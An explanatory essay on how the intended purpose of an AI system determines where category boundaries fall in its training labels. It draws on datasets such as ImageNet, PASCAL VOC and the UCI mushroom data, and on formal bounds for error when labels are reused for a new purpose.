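# How the purpose of an AI system shapes the category boundaries in its training labels

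## What does it mean for a purpose to fix a category boundary?

Many AI systems learn to sort things from examples that people have already labelled. A spam filter learns from messages marked "spam" or "not spam", and a tumour detector from scans that radiologists have read. Often, people cannot assign these labels without knowing what the system is for. For example, someone sorting animal photographs into "cat" and "not cat" might come to a tiger. The tiger counts as a cat if the system is meant to find felines, but not if it is meant to find animals that are safe to pet. The person can already see that the animal is a tiger, so looking harder at the photograph will not settle which label to use.

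A system's purpose changes the correct label for some items but not others. A house cat is a feline and (usually) safe to cuddle, so its label is the same whether the system is meant to identify felines or animals that are safe to cuddle. A tiger is a feline but isn't safe to cuddle, so its label depends on the purpose. Cassie Kozyrkov, in *Staying Safe in the AI Future*, a talk for software developers, draws the general lesson that a system's intended purpose determines its correct output, which makes the definition of success subjective. The people who build the system choose its purpose, but once they have chosen, whether a tiger is safe to cuddle is a question of fact.

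### How a model learns from labels

In supervised learning, a model is trained on examples that each come with a label, the answer the model should reproduce. The model takes an input, such as a photograph, and makes a prediction. The training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an introduction for people who work with data, describes this loop and gives the usual name for the correct answers, "ground truth".

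Developers also use ground truth to test a model. They hold back some labelled examples and count how often the model's answers match the labels. A score of 99% means only that the model agrees with the labels on 99% of those examples, whether or not the labels suit the developer's purpose. If every tiger in the training and test sets is labelled "cat", a model that calls tigers cats will score well, and a developer who wanted cuddly animals won't be able to detect the problem from the score.

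The labels come from annotators, who may be hired crowds, experts or other models. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* that a model usually needs at least tens of thousands of labelled bird pictures to recognise birds, in varied settings and with rare species among them. Developers write annotation guidelines to keep annotators consistent, setting out what each class includes and excludes. The category boundary is the rule for deciding which borderline items belong to a class. Guidelines may spell out part of that rule, and annotators supply the rest from habit, common sense or a guess at what the developer wants.

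Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, a 2022 interactive essay by Dylan Baker, describes a developer whose model tells shaded shapes from unshaded ones. The developer wants to know whether the model does worse on circles, triangles or rectangles. The annotators who must name the shapes ask what to do with the lumpy ones, and the developer can tell them to make their best guess or to choose "other". The model and its errors are the same either way, but the instruction changes which kind of shape it seems to perform worst on. Baker also takes a photograph of the Seattle skyline with boxes marked "building" and "tree", and relabels the same regions with terms such as "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". The new labels are accurate, but they would suit a user with unusual interests.

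The source purpose of a dataset is the use for which someone originally made its labels, and a new purpose is any later use of those labels or of a model trained on them. Even a plain "cat" label can have a source purpose. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs* traces a standard training set of about 23,400 pictures to Asirra, a CAPTCHA, which is a test that websites use to tell people from bots. The test only required telling cats from dogs, so it didn't need a rule on whether tigers count as cats.

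### Mistakes, disagreement and skewed samples

A boundary is purpose-specific when two competent people, both seeing an item clearly, would label it differently because they are labelling for different uses. Several more familiar problems also produce labels that a user will consider wrong, but they need different remedies.

A labelling mistake puts an item on the wrong side of a boundary that everyone accepts. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) built the *dopanim* dataset to study such mistakes. It contains about 15,750 pictures of look-alike animals in 15 classes, with known right answers. Twenty people labelled roughly 10,500 of the pictures, so researchers can compare their labels with the correct ones. Mistakes are also common in datasets that weren't built to study them. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick asked ecologists to check the 13,450 wild-animal pictures in the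 validation set of ImageNet-1k, which is widely used to compare vision models. The ecologists found that 12% of the pictures had the wrong label, and in some classes more than 90% did. They also found many classes that were ill-defined or overlapped. An expert can correct a wrong species label, but when two classes overlap, somebody first has to decide where one ends, and knowing a lot about animals may not settle that.

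Annotators can also disagree while following the same instructions. Parrish and colleagues ran a contest in which participants searched a large image collection for pictures they thought a model had mislabelled. This produced 10,668 image-label pairs. Nineteen annotators in the United States, Canada and India judged whether each label applied, and fourteen others rechecked most of the pairs. In 38.5% of cases, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the votes. This figure can't be applied to ordinary photographs, because the participants were looking for difficult ones. Annotators disagreed about whether "bird" covers a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, most of the Americans answered yes, most of the Canadians answered no, and every Indian annotator was unsure.

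Some of this disagreement may come from annotators silently assuming different purposes. They all had the same question, but they received it through a general-purpose checking system, without special training. Someone who imagined a birdwatching app would reject the roast chicken, while someone who imagined a recipe search might keep it. One way to find out is to tell the annotators the intended use and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the missing purpose was the cause.

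Other disagreements would probably remain even if annotators knew what the labels were for. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a comment from GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave five different answers, ranging from excitement and joy to gratitude alone. No emotion appeared in more than two of the answers, so choosing any single label would have meant overruling most of the annotators. Knowing the purpose of the labels would not have told them what the writer felt.

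Finally, a dataset may simply contain the wrong mix of items. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes ImageNet as a convenience sample of pictures that people posted on Flickr and other websites in the 2000s. It cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, in which changing the sampling strategy alone could greatly shift the measured accuracy of models. A set of cat pictures with no tigers has this kind of fault, and a developer can repair it by adding tigers, but someone still has to decide whether to label them as cats.

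### Ground truth as a construction

In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg and colleagues make a much broader claim than the tiger example requires. They argue that people construct every ground truth to fit a task, and that researchers are wrong to treat any of them as neutral measurements. The idea has a history in the sociology of science. Jaton's short earlier piece in Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, uses "ground-truthing" to mean building these datasets and using them to design and vouch for algorithms. Högberg and colleagues break that work into decisions about where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the classes, and who assigns them. Different decisions would have given a different ground truth for the same task.

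To help choose a landing site for a rover, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, and a new model reached 92%. Only the mission planners can determine which distinctions matter for choosing a site. If the coarser classes merge ground that a rover can cross with ground that would trap it, the 18-point gain in accuracy is of little use.

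They conclude from cases like this that reliability is "situated". A ground truth, and any model trained on it, is reliable in a particular context and is not guaranteed to be reliable elsewhere. They do not present situated reliability as something to compute. They also accept that ground truths made with this in mind will be sharper but usable in fewer contexts.

Not all of the decisions the paper describes reflect a purpose. In a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, a crater counted as "fresh" if it was missing from one image of the spot and present in a later one. A new crater with no earlier photograph would have failed the test. That boundary was the best the available images allowed, and nobody wanted it for its own sake. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shrank its images in the 1990s because computers were weak. The paper's mushroom dataset is more like the tiger example,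 because its makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class as a precaution.

Högberg and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that datasets are just the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that anyone who retraces the steps will find points where another choice would have led to a different result, and that ignoring those points makes better choices harder to imagine. The second treats the expert annotator as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that records without interpreting. They cite findings that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and add that crowds vary too. The third is that more data, or more kinds of data, will solve the problem. They reply that this may well improve performance across contexts but won't remove the element of choice. The last is that documenting all this is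 too much work, which they acknowledge is a burden but consider necessary.

The reply about more data is convincing, at least where purpose is concerned, because a million extra tiger photographs would not settle what an annotator should call them. The reply about experts is weaker. Two radiologists who disagree over a scan may be trying to detect the same tumour, and one of them may be wrong. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt oracles, but it does not show that the boundary of "tumour" changes with the system's use. The first reply shows that alternatives exist, but not how much they would differ. If almost every sensible alternative gave the same label to almost every item, a developer could accept the whole argument without changing how they label data.

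### Clusters in the world

There is a serious case that many categories follow real clusters, and that a change of purpose changes only how borderline cases are classified. House cats, for example, resemble one another in size, teeth, habits and ancestry, so people with very different interests will draw nearly the same line around them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disguised Queries*, illustrates the problem philosophically with an imaginary factory where workers sort furry blue eggs, called bleggs, from smooth red cubes, called rubes. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, while the other 2% contain palladium, the metal found in rubes. An object that looks exactly like a blegg but contains palladium should go in the rube bin, because the purpose of the sorting is to separate the metals. However, almost all bleggs glow in the dark, including those with palladium, so anyone who wants to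 know whether this object glows should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky argues that asking whether it is really a blegg stands in for different queries on different occasions. Changing where the line is drawn does not change the objects or their similarities.

Zack Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, argues against treating category boundaries as a mere expression of values. Sailors once had good reason to group dolphins with salmon and sharks, since the grouping correctly predicts fins and a streamlined body. It also predicts, wrongly, that dolphins lay eggs. Davis accepts that things cluster in more than one way, and that a person's interests may decide which properties to attend to. Given those properties, though, which things cluster together is a matter of fact, and a boundary that ignores the facts makes the label less informative. For example, suppose that two thirds of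 jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand one. The title then carries about 0.92 bits of information about pay (the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit). If employers give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs without changing the jobs themselves, the figure drops to about 0.25 bits.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Högberg and colleagues need not hold that every boundary is as good as any other, and Davis accepts that sailors and biologists can both have a useful category. They differ in emphasis, over how much choice the facts leave in drawing a boundary. That will vary from one category to the next, and even within a category some cases leave less room than others, since the sailor and the biologist agree about salmon, guppies and trout but disagree about dolphins.

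However, purposes can differ on clear cases as well as those "at the edges". A tiger is clearly a feline and clearly not a tame animal, and a rabbit is the reverse. The two purposes depend on different properties, so they pick out different groups, which happen to overlap at the house cat. Annotators who all work for one of these purposes will therefore agree about the tiger at once, and a later user cannot tell from their agreement that another purpose would classify it differently.

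Written definitions may not give a warning either. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, another essay in the same debate, describes a definition as a pointer that helps people pick out the same thing in their own picture of the world, using clear-cut features because those are easy to check. Annotation guidelines work similarly. A developer with pets in mind might define a cat by its whiskers, soft paws and retractable claws. That definition would work well for pictures taken in people's homes, but it would also include tigers in pictures taken at a zoo.

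## How does a purpose get into the labels and then disappear from view?

Before labeling begins, a team has usually decided what its system should predict, which classes to offer and how to handle awkward cases. It may also have decided to take the labels from existing records instead of using annotators. Any of these decisions can build a purpose into the labels. The team knows why it made them, but someone who downloads the dataset years later may see only the class names.

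### Choosing what to predict

Developers often start from a goal that is too vague for a model to learn, and replace it with something they can count. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to predict "creditworthiness" and instead predicts the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. The employer might have personable people in mind, but sales figures are easier to track, so a "good" employee becomes one with high predicted sales. That label suits an employer who cares only about revenue, but a manager looking for someone to train new staff could easily misread it.

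Universities face a similar choice when they decide which applicants to fund. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how far a discount would sway each applicant. It can then split $20,000 among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees, instead of giving it all to one needy student as a scholarship. A university that wanted the most diverse intake with a given graduation rate would have to predict something else and would probably fund different students.

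### Choosing the classes

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge was an annual computer vision contest that began in 2005. Its 2007 edition had 20 classes, from aeroplanes to sofas. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain that they chose many of the classes to test the limits of the competing methods. They included both cats and dogs because the two look alike, and chairs partly because chairs are "defined functionally, rather than visually". The organisers had no practical need to find chairs, but a household robot looking for something that will bear a person's weight might need a class that includes low walls and sturdy crates.

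The organisers' diagram of the classes puts cats and dogs on a "domestic" branch, next to a "farmyard" branch for cows, horses and sheep. This suggests that they had pets in mind, which would leave out the tiger. Most of the words they used to search the photo-sharing site Flickr for candidate cat pictures, such as "kitten", "tabby" and "stray", also suggest domestic cats, although they also tried "feline", which could have turned up a tiger. However, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007), the documentation released with the data, lists "bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep" together, so a user who reads only that list does not see the word "domestic".

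Even a class as simple as "person" can cover different things in different datasets. Everingham and colleagues remark that in earlier datasets "person" had practically meant "pedestrian". Their dataset also included people riding horses and sitting on buses, because they drew on ordinary holiday and family photographs.

A class list can keep more of the reasoning behind its categories. AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled sounds, has a short definition for each class. *Cat* covers sounds of "the familiar, furry, domestic carnivorous mammal". It belongs to *Domestic animals, pets*, a class defined by the company, protection and entertainment the animals provide to people. Lions and tigers are in a separate class, *Roaring cats*, among the wild animals. A user can therefore see why tigers are separated from pet cats. But *Growling* appears under dogs, pet cats, roaring cats and wild canids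 alike, so anyone who used its 787 annotations alone could not separate pets from wild animals.

### Rules and cut-offs

Annotators also need rules for cases that a class name leaves open. CAM2, a project at Purdue University, published a labelling guide mostly copied from the VOC 2007 guidelines. Its class "boat" includes "Ships, rowing boats, pedaloes but not jet skis". The class "train" includes single carriages but not trams, and "bicycle" includes tricycles and unicycles. Under the guide, annotators should label an object on a poster if the picture is photorealistic, but skip it if it is a cartoon.

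These rules are reasonable for a contest based on everyday photographs. But a harbour authority watching for small craft would want the jet skis, and a city measuring its rail traffic would probably want the trams. The guide gives no reasons for either exclusion, so a new user can't tell whether the organisers considered such uses and rejected them. By copying the rules, the Purdue project adopted boundaries that other people had drawn for a contest.

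Some rules set a cut-off on a continuous quantity. The same guide tells annotators to skip an object if less than 10–20% of it is visible, and to use their discretion about very small ones. This keeps objects that are nearly impossible to identify out of a contest. For a car's braking system, however, a child mostly hidden behind a parked van may be the most important object in the picture. If annotators skip the child, a test based on their labels will normally count it as an error when a detector finds the child. Adult, a widely used census dataset, also sets a cut-off on a continuous quantity, in this case income.

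### Merging the awkward class

Sometimes a team merges a class that doesn't fit its task into another class. Researchers and teachers have used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* dataset (1987) for decades. It describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, using 22 features such as odour, cap colour and gill size. Its source, an Audubon Society field guide, put each species in one of three groups: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset combines the last two groups under the label "p" for poisonous and labels the first "e" for edible.

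This merge does little harm to someone deciding what to eat. A forager should leave both kinds of mushroom alone, since eating a poisonous one may be fatal and rejecting a harmless one only means missing a meal. The merge is a problem for someone studying toxins. Suppose a model finds that mushrooms with a certain gill colour are usually labelled "p". The colour might go with a poison, or it might be common among species whose edibility the guide's author could not establish, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

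The repository's description mentions the merge, but a reader can't tell which rows it affected. The file has no species column, so a reader can't look a mushroom up in the field guide, and Högberg and colleagues note that nobody preserved the distinction elsewhere. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, report that the intermediate data and the method for generating the 8,124 entries were never published. About 48% of the entries are labeled "p", and a reader can't work out from the file how many of those are merely doubtful. Högberg and colleagues wonder how many machine learning papers would have reached different conclusions with all three classes.

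Users who get high scores have little reason to look into the purpose behind the labels. Wagner and colleagues found that odour alone is so closely tied to the label (a correlation of 0.91) that the task is almost trivial. They complain that people use the dataset to show that it is simple to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, when the field guide itself warns that no simple rule exists.

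The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* (2023) is a larger replacement for the 1987 data, based on a different book, with 353 simulated mushrooms for each of 173 species, or 61,069 in all. It keeps the two original classes so that researchers can compare results. The new book sorts mushrooms into edible, inedible and poisonous, and the dataset merges the last two into "poisonous". An inedible mushroom may be harmless and just too tough or bitter to enjoy, which is different from one whose safety nobody has established. The dataset nevertheless repeats the 1987 wording and describes the merged group as species of unknown edibility. The two "poisonous" classes therefore share a name and a description but probably contain different mixtures.

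The merge was a precaution in 1987, but in the later dataset it was mainly a way to stay compatible with an existing benchmark. Wagner and colleagues still showed some concern for the forager by scoring their models with a measure that gives extra weight to catching every poisonous mushroom. This time a user can also undo the merge, because the team released its code and a table naming each species. Anyone with the book can look up the species and restore the third group.

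### Borrowing labels from records

A team can avoid annotation by using records that someone else already keeps. The result is often a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the user cares about. For example, developers of crime prediction systems have used police arrest records as labels for crime. An accurate arrest record can still be a poor label for crime, because arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law. Medical developers have used billing and cost records as proxy labels too.

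Passi and Barocas point out that arrests are a racially biased measure of crime and that ordinary testing will not expose the bias. If two groups commit an offence equally often but the police arrest members of one group twice as often, a model trained on the arrests will rate that group as the greater risk. It will still score well on test data labelled in the same way. To discover the problem, the developer would need information from another source about who committed the offence.

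Högberg and colleagues warn that two hospitals may use the same label somewhat differently because they organise their work differently. A developer who pools the hospitals' data would then have one label with two different category boundaries.

### How the reasons get lost

Much of the reasoning behind a label is never written down. Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team, including its work on a special financing project for car loans. They found that people kept renegotiating what the problem was and rarely discussed the ethical side of those choices explicitly. They argue that teams adjust their objectives to fit the available data and methods, as well as the other way round. CRISP-DM, a widely adopted guide to data mining projects, includes a step for converting a business goal into a technical problem but leaves how to do this largely unexplained.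 The goal in a project's opening document may therefore differ from the problem the team ends up labeling data for.

The meaning of a label can keep changing after labelling begins. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) studied teams whose domain experts did the labelling. They describe three ways these teams design their ground truth: from principles, by repeated revision, and by improvisation. Högberg and colleagues quote the Muller team's observation that labels are "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them". If a team revises or improvises, an item labelled in the first week may fall under a different rule from one labelled in the last, unless somebody relabels the earlier item.

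Florian Jaton concludes in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that ground truths are deliberate constructions that reflect the people who make them. The essay draws on 30 months Jaton spent embedded with AI teams as a scholar and technician. Jaton also calls ground truths "arbitrary", which seems too strong for a case like the mushrooms, where the maker had a good reason for the boundary. A ground truth can also stay in use despite doubts about its quality. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jaton of a benchmark for personalised cancer immunotherapy, which researchers kept using even though its accuracy was disputed, because they had no other working benchmark for the task.

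Close studies of particular teams can show how a boundary shifts, but they don't measure how often this happens or how many labels it affects. They also make it easier to see what a consistent dataset might conceal. The VOC organisers, for example, brought the 2007 annotators together for an annotation "party" at the University of Leeds, discussed the guidelines with them and watched to check that they followed them. An organiser then checked every annotation. By the time Everingham and colleagues wrote their paper, users had reported only one error, in the recorded viewpoint of an object. But annotators who settle a question in person don't need to write down the answer, and the more consistently everyone applies it, the less evidence there is in the labels that the question ever came up.

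The organisers also took many doubtful cases out of the scoring. They marked some objects as "difficult", and one criterion was uncertainty about the class, such as whether every animal in a distant herd was a cow or some were sheep. The contest did not score these objects. The organisers also left out pictures in which a group of people might count either as persons or as a crowd. This made the contest fairer, but it removed some of the items most likely to show that another user would draw the line elsewhere. The difficult objects remain in the data, but those with a doubtful class have the same mark as those that were small, badly lit or hard to recognise without context, so the mark cannot be used to tell them apart.

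ImageNet, with more than a million pictures in its best-known version, was too large for an annotation party. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers labeled the pictures. They chose classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered the names of each class into search engines. The class they searched for became the proposed label of every picture returned. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a description of one class and a grid of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained an object of that class. The makers kept a picture if a "convincing majority" of the workers selected it, using a different threshold for each class.

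The workers never had to choose between labels and did not know the other classes, even though the boundary of a class depends partly on the alternatives. A worker who sees a missile under the heading "projectile" will reasonably accept it, unaware that ImageNet also has a class called "missile". The dataset has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who is not an expert may accept several of those labels for the same dog. The picture's label then depends on which search found it.

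Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures, ten from each class, to see what annotators would do when they could choose among several labels. They gathered possible labels from the predictions of ten models and had annotators remove the implausible ones. Other annotators then chose a label for each object in a picture and decided which object was the main one. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In nearly a third of those, the original label did not match the object annotators considered the main one.

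One picture with the ImageNet label "acoustic guitar" could just as well be labelled "stage". The better label depends on whether someone is cataloguing instruments or concert venues. Tsipras and colleagues found that the accuracy of existing models was roughly 10% lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when they accepted the label of any object in the picture. Many of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore correct labels for another object in the picture. The annotators in this study were also untrained, so their choice of main object is only another opinion, but unlike the original workers, they could see the alternative labels.

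A majority vote hides disagreement among workers, because a picture that barely passed the threshold gets the same label as one that every worker accepted. Högberg and colleagues report that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label ImageNet, and find that the documentation of its most popular version contains too little information about the sources, classes and annotators for a new user to judge whether it suits their needs. The VOC release is more informative. For each object it gives the class, a box showing its position, the viewpoint where the annotators recorded one, and whether the object is cut off or difficult. However, Everingham and Winn refer the reader to the challenge's website for the annotators' detailed guidelines, so anyone can pass on a complete copy of the data without the guidelines.

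## What goes wrong, formally, when the purpose changes?

Suppose a developer downloads a dataset without its guidelines and trains a model on it for a purpose the dataset's creators did not have in mind. The model's error rate will depend on how well it learned the labels and on how much those labels differ from the ones the developer needs. With only the dataset, the developer can measure how well the model learned the labels, but not how much they differ from the ones needed.

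### The boundary disagreement rate

Call the source purpose A and the new purpose B. Each item has a correct label for A, written Y_A, and a correct label for B, written Y_B. The boundary disagreement rate, d, is the probability that the two labels differ for an item drawn at random from the population where the developer will use the model:

d = P(Y_A ≠ Y_B)

Let e_A be the model's error rate for purpose A, and e_B its error rate for purpose B. If the model is wrong about an item for B, then either it is also wrong for A or the two purposes disagree about the item. So e_B can't be more than d + e_A. And if the purposes disagree about an item, the model must be wrong for at least one of them, because it gives only one answer. So d can't be more than e_A + e_B. Putting these together gives:

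d − e_A ≤ e_B ≤ d + e_A

For example, if a model is wrong 5% of the time for purpose A, and the correct label differs between A and B for 20% of items, the model will be wrong between 15% and 25% of the time for purpose B. The exact figure depends on which items it gets wrong. When there are only two possible labels, a wrong label for A is the correct label for B on any item where the two purposes require different labels. If all the model's mistakes for A are on those items, its error for B is 15%. If none are, it is 25%, and if the mistakes are statistically independent of where the labels differ, it is 23%.

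As the model gets better at A, both limits approach d, and a model that is perfect for A is wrong for B at exactly the rate d. More training on the old labels can therefore make the model worse for the new purpose. If the developer removed the remaining mistakes for A from the model with a 15% error rate for B, its error rate for B would rise to 20%.

A test set that inherits A's labels cannot reveal any of this, because the score is calculated without Y_B and is the same whether d is zero or 60%. A bigger test set of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of e_A but no information about d. To estimate d, somebody has to label at least a sample of items for B.

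### The tiger in numbers

The table divides animals into four kinds and gives their numbers in two imaginary collections of 1,000 photographs.

| Kind of animal | Safe to cuddle? | Feline? | First collection | Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House cats | Yes | Yes | 600 | 300 |
| Wild cats | No | Yes | 50 | 500 |
| Tame non-felines | Yes | No | 150 | 50 |
| Other animals | No | No | 200 | 150 |

If a model perfectly identifies animals that are safe to cuddle, and someone then uses it to detect felines, it will mislabel the wild cats and the tame non-felines. These make up 200 of the 1,000 photographs in the first collection, so the model is 80% accurate as a feline detector. It finds 600 of the 650 felines, but it misses every wild cat and labels every pet rabbit a feline.

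At the zoo, the two purposes require different labels for 550 of the 1,000 photographs, so the same model is 45% accurate. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate, and labelling every animal a feline would be 80% accurate. The mix of animals has changed, but the model and the two definitions have not, so a boundary disagreement rate measured in one population can't be assumed to hold in another.

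The rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious. If someone made the opposite switch and used a perfect feline detector to choose animals to cuddle, the detector would also be 80% accurate on the first collection, but its mistakes would include recommending 50 wild cats.

### When only the inputs change

Distribution shift is the machine learning term for the problem of using a model on data that differ from its training data. It can happen without any change of purpose. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) gives an example using data on 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. A rule for predicting which customers would turn out "bad", built on data from just before the test period, became less accurate over time. The rule had not changed, so Hand attributes the decline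 to changes in the customers.

Such changes are hard to keep up with, because a bank can't be sure a two-year loan is good until the two years are over. Hand trained a simple linear model and a more complicated tree model on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers. The tree did better at first, but its advantage had faded by about the 40,000th customer. A bank that had waited for those first loans to finish could have started using the tree at roughly that point.

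The bank's definition of a bad customer stayed the same, so it could update the rule with newer loans labelled in the old way. This doesn't work when the purpose has changed, because more photographs labelled by whether the animal is safe to cuddle won't teach the model to detect felines.

The two problems can also occur together. In the tiger example, changing the purpose alone gives an error of 20%, and moving to the zoo as well raises it to 55%. Moving to the zoo alone would cause no error, but only because the example assumes a perfect model.

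### Cut-offs that depend on costs

Sometimes two users want to know the same thing but differ over which mistakes are worse. Suppose a model estimates that an item has probability p of being dangerous. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of calling a dangerous item safe. Calling the item dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and calling it safe has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The user should call it dangerous when the first cost is no greater than the second, which means when:

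p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1/1,001 probability of danger, or about 0.1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

The same mushroom can need different labels for different purposes, even when everyone agrees that it has a 2% chance of being poisonous. If a forager assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting an edible mushroom and 1,000 to accepting a poisonous one, the expected loss is 0.98 for rejecting this mushroom and 20 for accepting it, so the forager should treat it as poisonous. Someone sorting pictures for a photo library might consider the two mistakes equally bad, and should then label it edible. The 1987 mushroom dataset suits the forager because it merges mushrooms of unknown edibility with poisonous ones.

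If the photo library stores only its yes-or-no answers, the forager can't reuse them. Mushrooms with a 0.02%, 2% and 40% chance of being poisonous will all be labelled "edible", and the forager can't tell the first from the other two. If the library stores the probabilities, the forager can apply a lower cut-off. Storing them is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who expects other people to use their results.

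However, a very low cut-off works only with very accurate probabilities. Hand shows that random labelling mistakes pull a model's estimated odds towards even. Suppose annotators give the wrong label to 1% of the mushrooms in each class. A model that learns these labels accurately will give even a harmless mushroom a 1% chance of being poisonous, because 1% of harmless mushrooms are labelled poisonous. This makes no difference to the photo library, whose cut-off is 50%. But the forager's cut-off is 0.1%, so the forager would have to reject every mushroom. Labels that are good enough for the photo library can therefore be useless to the forager, even when both agree about what "poisonous" means.

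In *Elaboration on Two Points*, a comment on Hand's paper, Holte (2006) describes a method for comparing classifiers when nobody knows the costs or how common each class will be. Hand treats a change in the class definitions as a separate problem, and it is harder to fix.

### When the definition moves

Lenders commonly label a customer "bad" if they fall three months behind on repayments. Hand contrasts this difference of degree with a difference in kind, such as whether a patient has a tumour. If the economy changed, a lender might find a four-month rule more useful. Hand and Kelly (1999) add that the definition of a "good" customer depends on commercial factors, and that months in arrears are only one of several stand-ins for profitability.

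Labels made for one purpose can be poor ones for another. In *Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring*, a doctoral thesis that Hand supervised, Kelly (1998) points out that customers who miss payments may pay extra interest as a penalty. If they eventually repay everything, they may be among the bank's most profitable customers. The bank would label them bad if it wanted to avoid late payments, but good if it wanted to make money.

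Kelly distinguishes between two kinds of cut-off. A "classification threshold" applies to the model's estimated probability, like the forager's 0.1%. A "definition threshold" applies to the quantity that produced the labels, such as the number of months in arrears. A developer can change the classification threshold at any time. Changing the definition threshold is more serious, because the model's probabilities are still based on the old definition.

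Kelly tested how much the definition matters by training models on the same data with different definitions and comparing their predictions. Sometimes the change made little difference. In a set of 3,861 two-year loans, Kelly first counted a loan as bad if more than 70% of the interest was still unpaid at the end, then raised the threshold to 80%. The two models gave most applicants nearly the same probability, so the bank could have kept using the old one.

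Kelly defined an undesirable current account as one with a monthly debit turnover below £600, and then below £1,600. At a classification threshold of 50%, the models for the two definitions classified many accounts differently. But they ranked the accounts in nearly the same order, so the difference was easy to fix by moving the threshold. The £1,600 model at a threshold of 95% gave about the same results as the £600 model at 50%.

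Moving the threshold doesn't work if the two definitions rank the items differently. Kelly simulated three clusters of points on a plane, with mild cases at the bottom left, moderate ones at the bottom right and severe ones at the top right. A point's horizontal position best predicts its class if moderate and severe cases both count as bad, but its vertical position is the better predictor if only severe cases do. No threshold on the score of a model trained with one definition would reproduce the answers of a model trained with the other. Kelly found the same problem in real measurements of a silicon-germanium compound when the cutoff defining the classes moved between 12% and 6% germanium.

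A score for how safe an animal is to cuddle would put house cats near the top with rabbits, and tigers near the bottom with crocodiles. No cut-off on that score would separate felines from other animals. Storing the score instead of a yes-or-no label therefore helps only if the new purpose ranks items in much the same way as the old one.

Kelly's solution was to keep the underlying quantity and choose the definition when making each decision. One version finds the past customers who most resemble a new applicant and counts how many of them fell further behind than the bank will now tolerate. The bank can change its limit from three months to four without building a new model. In Kelly's simulations, this worked at least as well as models built for each definition. But the bank must have recorded how far behind each customer fell, and Hand says organisations often don't keep data in that much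 detail. The new definition also has to be a different cut-off on the same quantity, so a record of months in arrears would not be enough for a bank that now wanted to predict profit.

This solution was unnecessary for Kelly's credit data, where reasonable changes to the definition made the models only slightly worse. The examples in which the old model failed badly came from the simulations and the germanium data. Changing the definition may therefore do little damage when both definitions are cut-offs on the same quantity. The tiger example is more extreme because being a cat and being tame are different properties.

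Hand concludes that there is little point in perfecting a model for a definition that may soon change, and that simple models are often the better choice. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Hand agrees with the statistician Jerome Friedman that classification methods have advanced substantially, but says that uncertainty about class definitions affects the newer methods too. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker reason to prefer simple ones, since a simple model trained to find cuddly animals will also miss the tigers. Hand accepts that simple models won't necessarily do better, and that the result depends on how the two definitions differ.

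### What a trained network may still encode

A trained model may have preserved some of the original distinctions even if nobody kept them. A neural network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses these to choose a class. Tigers and house cats look different, so a network trained to label both "feline" may still give them different features. A developer could then keep most of the network and train only a new last layer, using a fairly small number of pictures labelled for the new purpose.

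However, long training may erase the difference. *Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space* (2026) describes a tendency called neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class converge on the class average. If the collapse were complete, every tiger and house cat in the training set would have the same features, and a new last layer could not tell them apart.

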